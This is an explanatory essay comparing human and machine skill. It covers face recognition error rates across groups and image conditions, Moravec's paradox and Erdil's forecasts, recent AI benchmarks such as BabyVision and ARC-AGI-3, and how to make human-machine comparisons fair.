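NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Grother describes a "capture envelope", a range of pose, lighting, sharpness and other factors within which programs work reliably. He thinks a leading program will find a person photographed within this envelope every time, if the database has a reasonably recent picture of them and nobody has manipulated the image. He lists very poor images, ageing over long periods, children and injuries as the main remaining sources of missed matches.

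### Whose faces cause the errors?

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. NIST compared how often searches for women from different regions produced a false match when the women weren't in its test database. In one example, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times as high. The examples seem to come from different programs, so large gaps between groups are evidently avoidable.

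The makeup of the database affects each gap. A program has more chances to make a mistake if the database contains more people who look like the one it is searching for, and this database held 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women. If nearly all false matches are between women from the same region, that difference explains a factor of about 3.4, and a factor of about 60 remains. The database held only 10,675 West African women, so by the same reasoning their false match rate per comparison must have been about 50 times the Eastern European rate, not 19 times.

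The same problem appears when a program compares just two photographs, with no database to complicate the results. Grother's talk gives results for one program on photographs of men aged 20 to 35, with a single threshold for everyone. The false match rates he highlights for different regions range from one in 24,000 to about one in 1,550.

Dooley and colleagues, by contrast, found no major differences by sex or skin type in the commercial systems. This is consistent with NIST's findings, because the Dooley test had only about 900 questions of each kind. If a program's false match rate were one in a million for one group and 200 times as high for another, the second rate would still be only one in 5,000, and a test of that size would probably show no false matches for either group. The academic networks made enough mistakes to compare, and they did worse on women and on people with darker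 skin, by about as much as the human participants did.

So programs can have much larger relative differences between groups than people do and still make fewer mistakes on every group. A person may be only 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they have seen when it is from another ethnic group, but they start from a much higher error rate than a program does. Whether the remaining machine errors are acceptable depends on how many comparisons the system makes, and some systems make billions.

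### Small faces and bad footage

Surveillance cameras often capture faces that are only a few pixels wide. Merino and colleagues tested how much this matters by showing 100 untrained people 320 pairs of police mugshots. They left one photograph in each pair sharp, and shrank the other and then enlarged it to match. The originals had about 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and the shrunken versions had between 5 and 30. They also gave the pairs to a network trained with ArcFace, using a threshold meant to allow one false match in 10,000.

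With 30 pixels between the eyes, people judged 66% of the pairs correctly and the network judged 97% correctly. With 10 pixels, people fell to 51% and the network to 95%. People remained fairly confident even when their answers were no better than guesses. The researchers used the same network to choose difficult pairs, which should, if anything, have made the test harder for it. "Unsure" seems to have counted as a wrong answer, which would have lowered the human scores.

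With 5 pixels between the eyes, people scored 36% and the network 27%. Merino and colleagues count this as a human win, but both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. This may be because the study used same-person pairs in which the person looked unusually different, and different-person pairs in which the two people looked unusually alike. Anyone who relied on general resemblance, which is nearly all that can be seen at this resolution, would tend to answer wrongly.

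The network's mistakes at this size are more worrying than its average suggests. It accepted about two thirds of the different-person pairs, at a threshold that should have accepted almost none. Grother shows the same fault in his talk, where tiny images of different people receive high similarity scores. A threshold that NIST or a vendor has tested on good photographs can therefore be meaningless on very poor ones, and users can't tell this from the score.

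In Nautilus' *Human Super-Recognizers See Faces Better Than AI* (2023), the psychologist James Dunn said that super-recognisers were more accurate than AI on blurred or pixelated pictures and when looking for one person in low-resolution footage of a crowd. "We don't really know why the AI hasn't caught up to the human yet," he added.

It now looks doubtful that super-recognisers can match machines on faces that are simply small. Merino and colleagues tested no super-recognisers, but at 10 pixels their network was 44 percentage points ahead of ordinary viewers. On the Glasgow and Oxford matching tests, super-recognisers beat typical viewers by only 13 and 7 points, so they would need a far bigger advantage on tiny faces to catch up with the network. They might well beat it at 5 pixels, but it isn't clear that such small images contain enough information for that to be useful.

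Real footage differs from the shrunken mugshots, which all showed people facing the camera in even light. A shop camera may film a moving person from above and in shadow. Video also shows someone's build and walk, which people can use but a face recognition program ignores. Dunn could still be right about such footage. To find out, researchers would have to test strictly selected super-recognisers and a current program on the same footage.

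Forensic experts are also less accurate when images are poor. In a study by Norell and colleagues, which Merino and colleagues review, 17 experts compared studio photographs with surveillance images. They were right 94 to 99% of the time with the best images and 45 to 54% of the time with the worst.

### Identical twins

In the twin study described earlier, Parde and colleagues showed 87 people pairs of photographs in which the second was taken from the front, at 45 degrees or in profile. Some of the different-person pairs were identical twins. Both the people and the network did worse on twins than on other pairs, and worse as the angle increased. But the network did at least as well as every participant in all but one condition.

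Twins are still a problem for machines. NIST (2022) devoted a report to them and now runs a separate test for telling them apart. Grother names twins and siblings as one reason why some wrong matches in a search score as high as correct ones. Apple says the chance of someone else unlocking a phone with Face ID is normally about one in a million, but warns that it is higher for twins and similar-looking siblings.

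These findings are compatible because the experiment measures how well a network ranks pairs of photographs, while the phone accepts or rejects each pair using a fixed threshold. Suppose a network gives two photographs of one woman a score of 0.80, and a photograph of her paired with one of her twin a score of 0.70. It has ranked the pairs correctly, which is all that a good AUC requires, but with a threshold of 0.36 it will accept both. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would exclude the twin but also reject many ordinary people whose photographs are a few years old.

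Identical twins are too common to ignore. They make up about 0.7% of people in the United States, so a database of 12 million Americans would contain around 84,000 of them. People usually learn to tell apart twins they know well, but the people in the experiment had no chance to do so.

### General AI models and familiar faces

General AI models that accept images can also compare two faces, but on the available evidence they do it less well than specialised programs. Hatef Otroshi Shahreza and Sébastien Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, tested open multimodal models on several standard collections, including Labeled Faces in the Wild. Without extra training for the task, the models did worse than specialised networks when the task required high precision. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Even so, a model that answers in words is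 awkward to use at a border, where the operator needs a finely graded score to limit false matches to one in a million. Some companies also train their models not to identify real people by their faces, so it can be hard to tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

The contests provide very little evidence about the skill that people are best at, recognising someone they know in everyday life. Labeled Faces in the Wild came closest to testing it, by accident, because viewers knew some of the celebrities. A phone that unlocks for its owner recognises a familiar face many times a day, but it only has to recognise one person, who holds it up and looks at it. Grother's search shows that a program can recognise a man in profile from a single portrait taken ten years earlier, which few strangers could do. But his friends have seen him thousands of times and could probably pick him out across a car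 park from his hair and walk. The NIST scores don't show whether a program with the same experience of him would do better.

The table gives the position on each task, with the date of the evidence.

| Task | Who leads | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching clear photographs of strangers | Machines, by a wide margin over ordinary people | Dooley and colleagues; NIST's tests show later gains | 2021, with machine results to 2026 |
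| Matching very difficult pairs | The best network was about level with examiners and well ahead of students | Phillips and colleagues | 2018 |
| Searching millions of photographs | Machines; the task is too large for a person | ID Tech Wire, *Face recognition* | 2024–2026 |
| Matching small but otherwise good images (10 to 30 pixels between the eyes) | Machines, over untrained people | Merino and colleagues | 2025 |
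| Matching tiny images (5 pixels between the eyes) | Neither; both did worse than chance | Merino and colleagues | 2025 |
| Recognising people in real surveillance footage | Unsettled; Dunn favours super-recognisers | Nautilus | 2023 |
| Telling identical twins apart in photographs | Machines at ranking pairs, but ordinary thresholds can let twins through | Parde and colleagues, *Face recognition* | 2023–2026 |
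| Matching faces with a general multimodal model | Specialised programs lead general models | Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel | 2025 |
| Recognising friends and relatives in everyday life | Unknown; these contests largely leave it untested | – | – |

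## Does a skill's evolutionary age predict how hard it is for machines?

Beating humans at face recognition is more impressive for a machine than beating them at chess only if face recognition is harder for machines. The usual argument that it is harder comes from Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

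Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes Moravec's evolutionary explanation for this. He argued that animals have been sensing and moving for so long that selection has made them very good at both, and that people do both so well they don't notice the difficulty. He called abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought it was not especially difficult in itself and seemed so only because people had not yet mastered it.

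Moravec's explanation gives a reason to expect old skills to be hard for machines to copy, but not to expect every new skill to be easy for them, since some tasks may be too hard for people and machines alike. It therefore supports only half of the popular claim that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

### Erdil's version

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, developed the idea further for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. He points out that age can't be the whole explanation, because communication is a very old skill and computers still exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore tries to identify which skills the brain performs with unusually good algorithms, starting from a rough comparison of resources.

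The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second on average. If each firing does about as much work as one basic operation in an artificial network, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, similar to a high-end AI chip. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so everything they have learned took 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. According to Erdil, leading AI systems were already using more computation than this in 2024, and much more data than a person ever takes in. People were still better at many things, so he concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for those things. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately, so the brain doesn't have better algorithms for everything.

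As Zador calculated, the genome is too small to specify the brain's connections, so Erdil thinks evolution improved how the brain learns rather than what it knows. Such improvements take a long time. Even antibiotic resistance can need hundreds of generations to spread through bacteria in a laboratory. He therefore expects machines to have most trouble with old skills where being better made a large difference to survival and reproduction, such as sight and movement. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage in a species whose other members are bad at it. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new for evolution to have improved it much.

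Nobody can measure how strongly selection acted on a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ in it. He takes small differences as a sign of heavy selection. One mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another, but no one's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's. If he is right, this also explains why Moravec's claim is surprising, because people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Chess looks harder than walking because few people play it well and nearly everyone can walk. Erdil's rule is that machines will probably learn a task early if the best people are far ahead of the typical person after equal training. He calls the overall picture speculative and treats this rule as one signal among many.

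### How the forecasts have done

Erdil expected software engineering, arts such as writing novels and composing music, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, and parts of senior management to be automated relatively early. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls such models "fantastic" at code, though with some gaps in reliability.

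Machines are much further from doing whole professional jobs. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long tasks from 11 fields, each limited to eight hours. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. Every model scored zero in law, and only one scored above zero in finance. Safety filters lowered some scores in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, but not in law or finance.

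Erdil forecast an order, not dates, so these results don't refute him. He would be wrong if machines started doing plumbers' work before they could do lawyers' work. Self-driving cars come closest to a counterexample. Driving depends on perception and quick movement, yet the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the Normal Tech essay, says these cars are already much safer than human drivers. Erdil could reply that a car needs no hands, and that the self-driving car company Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

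Steve Newman reached a similar view by comparing chess with multiplication. In Am I Stronger Yet? he argues that the better suited people are to a task, the longer machines will take to catch up, which he realised while writing was a restatement of Moravec's paradox. In early 2025 his example of a task that still favoured people was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model had reportedly solved 92% of the public ones, but at a cost of about $2,900 each, while Newman could usually see the key idea in five to ten seconds. He expected the cost to fall, and by July 2026, according to Alberto, GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90% on these puzzles and on a harder second set at negligible cost.

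Newman's rule is difficult to test without an independent measure of how well people suit a task. If the only evidence that people suit it is that machines still do it badly, nothing could disprove the rule. Erdil's version is easier to test, because age and variation could each predict a task's difficulty for machines incorrectly.

### Is there a pattern to explain?

Narayanan doubts that a task's difficulty for people predicts its difficulty for machines. In his January 2026 essay, he notes that nobody has taken a fair sample of tasks, measured how hard each is for people and for machines, and plotted the results. Researchers pay attention to tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses or measuring an image's brightness, or tasks that seem hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or share prices.

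An invented example shows how misleading a selective choice of examples could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is then zero. Now suppose researchers discuss all 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 10 of the tasks that are easy for both and 10 of those that are hard for both. Among these 220 tasks, the correlation is −0.82. The researchers would see a strong paradox that came entirely from their choice of examples.

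Narayanan also attacks the evolutionary explanation. Moravec was impressed by programs such as STRIPS, which in the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks. Such programs worked only in small worlds with complete rules, and they broke down when researchers applied them to real problems. Real problems need common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves list as hard for machines. Narayanan suggests there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

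His third objection is computer vision, which used to be a standard example of the paradox. Researchers stopped citing it after about 2012, when deep neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Most of the scientific ideas behind those networks already existed when Moravec published his book, but the networks also needed graphics processors, which researchers had only recently begun to use for AI. If a shortage of suitable hardware held computer vision back, the evolutionary age of vision had little to do with the delay.

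Defenders of Moravec's explanation have a fairly good answer to the sampling objection. The explanation concerns old skills, so share prices and hit songs don't count against it. Only an old skill that machines copied easily would. Animals have sensed light for hundreds of millions of years, but a cheap light meter isn't a counterexample, because seeing a white shirt as white even in shadow, as people do, is harder than measuring brightness. Erdil also drew his list of forecasts from jobs in the economy rather than from problems that AI researchers find interesting, though he didn't take a systematic sample either.

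The objection about reasoning is more damaging. Moravec wrote that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it, so a defender of the theory can accept that open-ended reasoning is hard for machines. But then the theory is little help in predicting how hard a particular reasoning task will be, because the defender can attribute a machine's failure to the old abilities the task depends on and its success to reasoning being new.

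### How long machines took to pass people

The research group AI Impacts has tried to measure how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to above the best people. For board games, the table below uses *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). The row on the video game StarCraft uses *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020), and the row on photographs uses *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020).

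| Task | From first attempt to human beginner | From beginner to top human level or above |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 4 years, from 1951 | about 38 years, to 1994 |
| Chess | about 0 years, in 1957 | about 49 years, to 2006 |
| Go | under 19 years, from 1968 | more than 30 years, to 2017 |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years |
| Naming objects in photographs | more than 14 years, to 2012 | 3 years, to 2015 |

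Chess programs played like beginners almost as soon as they could play a whole game, then took about half a century to pass the best players. Programs that name objects took a long time to match an ordinary person, but passed a trained one within another three years. This fits Erdil's account quite well. If selection made nearly everyone good at seeing, then even the lowest human standard is high, and the best people are not far above it. Selection did not do this for chess, so human ability at it varies widely.

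But the three years may mostly reflect how AI Impacts measured people. In this task, the player gets five guesses at the category of a photograph. The standard for an ordinary person was an error rate of 19%, the median of just five people (the researchers and a few friends). The top standard was 5.1%, the error rate of the better of two people who had studied the categories. One program reached an error rate of 15.3% in 2012, and another reached 4.5% in 2015. In chess, the top standard is the best of many millions of players. If it were the better of two people who had practised for a while, machines would have crossed the human range in chess much sooner.

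The chess dates are uncertain too. The rating of 800 for a 1957 program comes from a later book by Moravec, who gives no source for it. The end date is 2006 because the program Rybka reached 2902 that year on a Swedish list of engines, above Kasparov's best rating of 2851. Humans are rated on a separate list, so the comparison doesn't show exactly when machines passed people. Using Deep Blue's 1997 victory as the end date would give a span of 40 years.

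The total time from first attempt to top human level differs little between old skills and new ones. Draughts took 43 years, and chess and Go each took 49. AI Impacts could not establish when researchers first tried to automate image classification, so it used a program from 1998 as the latest possible start. But researchers were working on computer vision in the 1960s, and counting from then gives about 50 years for image classification too. More cases would help, but they are difficult to find. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to collect such times but changed direction, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts.

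Speech recognition doesn't settle whether a skill's evolutionary age predicts its difficulty for machines. It draws on both hearing, which is ancient, and complex language, which is much newer. In 2016 a Microsoft team reported that its program transcribed recorded telephone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers. Machines had passed people at chess long before that, but they passed them at Go slightly later, even though people invented Go only a few thousand years ago.

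Household work is the strongest support for Moravec's claim. Our ancestors were grasping things long before there were people, and in 2026 Narayanan still listed robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers among the things people are waiting for. But he warns against relying on this, because computer vision looked just as hard until shortly before it improved.

### Why faces don't fit

In 2007, programs beat students at matching photographs of strangers. AI Impacts dates the first program that equalled untrained people at naming objects to 2012, five years later. Both tasks use old abilities, and recognising individuals was surely valuable to our ancestors, so Erdil's two conditions give no obvious reason why machines would succeed at faces first.

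Faces also complicate Erdil's use of variation. Almost everyone has had years of practice with faces, as the rule requires, yet people still vary widely at matching them. For face memory, most of the variation appears to be genetic. By Erdil's reasoning, such large differences are a sign of weak selection, so machines should have learned the task early, and they did. Age and variation therefore give conflicting predictions for faces, and the one based on variation was more accurate.

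Someone who believes that evolutionary age predicts difficulty can still account for the machines' success at face recognition by saying that selection favoured recognising familiar people, not matching photographs of strangers. This is plausible, but if it is right, the contests have hardly tested the skill that evolution perfected, and the machines' success gives less reason for alarm.

Erdil also allows for a simpler explanation. He expects machines to learn a task earlier if they can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Face recognition programs train on the faces of far more people than any one person knows, and this may have outweighed any advantage natural selection gave humans.

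### Tests that small children pass

Much of the recent evidence comes from tests on which people do well without special training. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) collected 388 picture questions that depend as little as possible on language or knowledge. The viewer might have to follow one line through a tangle, count the blocks in a pile, or find two identical shapes. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered 94.1% correctly. The best multimodal model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 49.7% correctly, and the next best, GPT-5.2, answered 34.4%.

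Children took a shorter version with 20 questions. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 points below typical six-year-olds. The comparison is rough because each age group had only 20 children and all the children came from one school.

Chen and colleagues think that models lose information when they turn a picture into words. A phrase such as "curves down and to the left" fits many lines, so a model that relies on it can switch to the wrong line where two lines cross. Gemini counted blocks correctly in only 20.5% of pictures, while adults counted them correctly in every picture. Models did better when they could reduce a puzzle to a rule. For example, one model solved 70% of the questions about rotating patterns.

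This supports Moravec less strongly than it seems to, even though the same models do well on examinations meant for experts, because the questions don't test only what infants can do. The researchers drew on textbooks for children under 12, and the tasks include metro maps and folded paper, which are cultural inventions. Adults got only 77.8% right when they had to picture a cube unfolded. The results also apply only to general models, the best of which solved just 30% of the mazes. A short program can solve mazes without error, and writing one is a routine exercise for a programmer. How hard a task is for machines therefore depends on the kind of machine as well as on the task.

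ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, shows how quickly a gap of this kind can close. It consists of simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. People with no preparation solved all 135 of them, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports. A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs:

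score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The human count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary person who finished every level would usually score below 100% too. The formula can therefore give a very low score to a model that finishes a level inefficiently, but this can't explain all of the early results. The foundation planned to stop models after about five times the human number of actions, and a model that finished every level at that limit would score (1/5)² = 4%. The best score at launch was 0.37%, so even the leading model must have failed most levels.

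GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions, which let a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. When Astra could also keep its earlier reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

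Memory seems to have been a large part of the problem. OpenAI had reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. With these changes, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official conditions. OpenAI has an interest in explaining away a low score, but Astra's results under the two sets of conditions also suggest that memory mattered. People would also find the games much harder if they kept forgetting why they had made their last move.

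Training probably helped as well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, and did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. The ARC Prize team credits better reasoning instead. Both explanations could be partly right, and neither involves evolution. People's evolutionary head start was the same in March and September, so it can't explain why the machines' scores changed, though it may help explain why they began so low.

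Astra's method fits one part of Newman's argument, that machines overtake people by finding a new way to play the game. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves, which is probably not how most people approach a puzzle on a screen.

### Data, feedback and rules

Narayanan's essay suggests other reasons why some tasks are harder for machines. Chess has a closed set of rules, so a program can play millions of games against itself and get a clear result as soon as each one ends. A program can't write millions of legal arguments and get immediate feedback on which ones were good. In medicine, a program is limited by what people have discovered so far, however well it reasons. These limits apply to people too and have nothing to do with biology.

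The table compares these explanations with evolutionary age. The entries in the middle columns are rough judgements, and several could be argued over.

| Task | Old and useful to our ancestors? | Plenty of examples to learn from? | Clear feedback? | Where machines stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No | Yes, from self-play | Yes | Beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Matching strangers' faces | Partly | Yes | Yes | Passed students in 2007 |
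| Naming objects in photographs | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Passed a trained person in 2015 |
| Transcribing telephone speech | Partly | Yes | Yes | About level with professionals in 2016 |
| Proving theorems | No | Some | Yes | Solving open problems in 2026 |
| Long legal tasks | No | Few | Rarely | Zero on GDPx in 2026 |
| Household chores | Yes | Few | Slow and costly | Still behind people in 2026 |

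Closed rules can't be essential, because machines do well with photographs and telephone calls, which have none. They aren't enough either, because models failed at the ARC-AGI-3 games when they had to discover the fixed rules. Examples and feedback explain the results better, because machines have done well at every task in the table that has clear feedback and at least a fair supply of examples, whether the skill is old or new. Law helps separate age from feedback as explanations, because it is a new skill that lacks feedback. Its newness suggests that it should be easy for machines, but so far it has been hard, as the lack of feedback would suggest. This evidence is limited, because it comes from a single test with strict marking.

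These predictors also have weaknesses. The tasks in the table are famous ones, so Narayanan's complaint about sampling applies here too. The supply of data depends partly on human decisions. Image programs improved after researchers released a huge labelled collection of photographs in 2009, and nothing about vision determined that date. Someone who knows that data matters can predict that a machine will learn a task soon after people gather enough examples of it, but not when people will gather them.

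Evolutionary age may still be a useful clue, because it affects how much data exists. People have to teach culturally learned skills, so they write them down in textbooks, and chess players record their games. But people seldom record how they pick up a cup, because nobody needs to be taught. Machines will therefore often have few examples of an old skill and be slow to learn it, even if it isn't inherently difficult. Face recognition would probably have had the same problem if people hadn't taken billions of photographs of one another and put names to a great many of them.

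## What makes a comparison of human and machine skill fair?

Dates such as 1997 for chess and 2007 for strangers' faces come from contests in which machines outscored people on the same task. But a score depends on more than skill. People get tired, and they guess when they have no reason to try. A program may have to choose from a list of answers, none of which fits the picture.

What makes a comparison fair depends on the claim it is meant to support. A border agency choosing between officers and software mainly needs to know which makes fewer mistakes. Someone who concludes that machines now recognize faces better than people do is making a claim about ability, and has to rule out other reasons for the difference in scores.

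### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

Psychologists who study babies depend on the distinction between what babies know and what they can do. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know that things fall and just have poor control of their hands. Accounting for physical limits can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to talk, but that might only be because they can't make the sounds. So researchers taught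 sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Firestone wants researchers to take the same care with machines, and one way is to give the machine human limits. A network receives every pixel exactly, unlike the eye, and changes too small for people to notice can make it mislabel a picture completely. Some researchers took these errors as proof that networks see nothing like people do, but the errors may come from the difference in input. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that still fooled them. A picture of a cat altered in this way had visibly doglike features, and people who were shown it briefly also called it a dog.

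Researchers can also test people under the machine's limits. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick a label from a fixed list and can't describe the pattern as stripes. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from labels on the same list, the participants' choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict. Sometimes it is fairer to give people and machines different versions of the task, just as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money.

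The distinction is difficult to draw in chess. Firestone points out that game-playing programs calculate faster than any person can. An experimenter could slow an engine to a few positions per second, but slow calculation may not be a superficial limit on human chess, because a master's knowledge of which moves to examine is largely a way of coping with it. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns that researchers can define a competence in different ways, so a disagreement about what matters can look like a disagreement about facts.

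### A network that beat people at closed shapes

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, recommend five precautions:

1. Isolate the property under study, because people and machines differ in many ways at once.
2. Make the conditions as similar as possible.
3. Remember that a method which works may not be the only one that does.
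4. Test whether the result holds for other material.
5. Don't assume that a machine solves a problem as a person would.

One of their own experiments shows why these are needed. Each drawing contained an outline of three to nine straight lines, either closed or open, and some shorter lines as decoys. People identified the closed shapes 88% of the time. A network trained first on ordinary photographs and then on these drawings was right 99.95% of the time. These scores alone don't show that machines have surpassed people at seeing closed shapes.

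Funke and colleagues then changed the drawings without retraining the network. It still worked on outlines that had more sides and on gently curved ones, as long as they weren't too big. But its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing when the colour or thickness of the lines changed. Switching from black lines to white made no real difference to people, who were right 91% of the time with the white ones.

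The researchers also trained a network that could use only small patches of the picture, 33 pixels across, so it could never follow a whole outline. It still got nearly 90% right. All the decoy lines were at least 32 pixels long, so any shorter line with a loose end had to belong to an open outline. The designers hadn't noticed this clue. The original network evidently relied on something else, because it did well on some drawings that the small-patch network got wrong. Nobody established what that was, and Funke and colleagues acknowledge that the original network's failures don't prove it had no concept of a closed shape.

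Face tests can contain accidental clues too, such as the duplicate photographs that Dooley and colleagues found in the celebrity collections. Face test results can also fail to carry over to new conditions. For example, the network that Merino and colleagues tested failed on tiny images.

### Who chose the questions?

Funke and colleagues also re-examined a result that had made machines look worse than people. In 2016 Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs of objects until more than half of their human viewers failed to recognise them. Recognition fell suddenly, and the "recognition gap" measures the size of that fall. If 90% of people recognise one crop and 20% recognise a slightly smaller one, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer programs, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses critical features that the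 programs lacked.

But they had chosen the crops by finding the point at which people failed, and a program might also fail suddenly at a different point. When Funke and colleagues had a network choose its own crops by the same kind of search, the average gap in its confidence in the right answer was 0.99. The human gap is measured as a share of viewers, so the two figures don't show that the network fails more sharply than people do. The network's result does remove the evidence that only people fail suddenly.

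The fairness of a face test depends on how researchers choose its items. Choosing pairs of faces that confuse a program, as Merino and colleagues did, should bias the test against that program, and choosing pairs that confuse people should bias it against people.

Even a careful comparison can soon be out of date. As an example of a deep difference, Firestone cites experiments in which nine networks did barely better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem that people solve after six examples, the best network was still near chance after a million. Funke and colleagues then used 28,000 examples to train a larger network, which had already learned from photographs, to high accuracy on such problems. Firestone mentions this result but calls the method inefficient, and with only 1,000 examples the larger network struggled more with sameness than with spatial relations.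 The evidence still supports the claim that machines need more practice than people, but not the stronger claim that they can't do the task.

### Which people?

Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean measuring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Some researchers tested children on a parent's lap but chimpanzees behind plexiglass with a stranger, then credited the children's better results to superior minds.

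Buckner thinks critics make a similar mistake when they complain that networks need far more examples than people do. The usual illustration is AlphaGo, which learned from 160,000 recorded games of Go and more than 100 million games against itself. Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, can't have played more than 50,000. But Buckner argues that people get more examples than they realise. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 separate images a second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. The brain also replays experiences during sleep. Buckner would therefore credit the baby with tens of thousands of examples rather than one.

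This seems reasonable for toys, although successive views are nearly identical, so each can't be worth as much as a new photograph. It helps less with Go, because Lee would have had to replay each of his games about 2,000 times to match AlphaGo's total.

Human skill at recognising faces is especially easy to idealise, because people recognise their friends so well that it can seem amazing when a program beats them at matching strangers. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and choose people who are too easy to beat. A program that outscores bored, rushed or untrained volunteers may not outscore anyone else.

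Standards for human baselines, the measured human scores against which researchers judge machines, are meant to prevent both mistakes. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, proposed one for comparisons with machine learning. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the participants' incentives, time and resources, and any differences between the human test and the machine's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why. None of these items is specific to chemistry or biology.

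The number of people tested matters because a small group can be unusually good or bad by luck. Suppose scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of five people will typically differ from the population's average by about 10/√5 = 4.5 points, and the average of 100 people by about 1 point. A program that beats the average of five people by three points may therefore not be better than the average person.

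Motivation seems to matter less, at least for short tests. *ChatBench* (2025) compared online workers who earned extra for correct answers with workers who did not. Both groups answered mathematics questions, some alone and some with an AI model's help. The group offered the bonus had the higher average in 19 of 27 conditions, when chance alone would give 13 or 14, but the improvement was small. Payment might make more difference on a long, tedious test, such as one with hundreds of pairs of faces.

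*STREAM (ChemBio)* also calls for an explanation if the human score is neither an average nor the same kind of statistic as the machine's. The pooled human score on Labeled Faces in the Wild would have needed such an explanation.

### Equally accurate, differently wrong

Two judges can have the same accuracy and still make their mistakes on different items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with a statistic they call error consistency. They count two judges as agreeing on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong, then correct for the agreement that would occur by chance:

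error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

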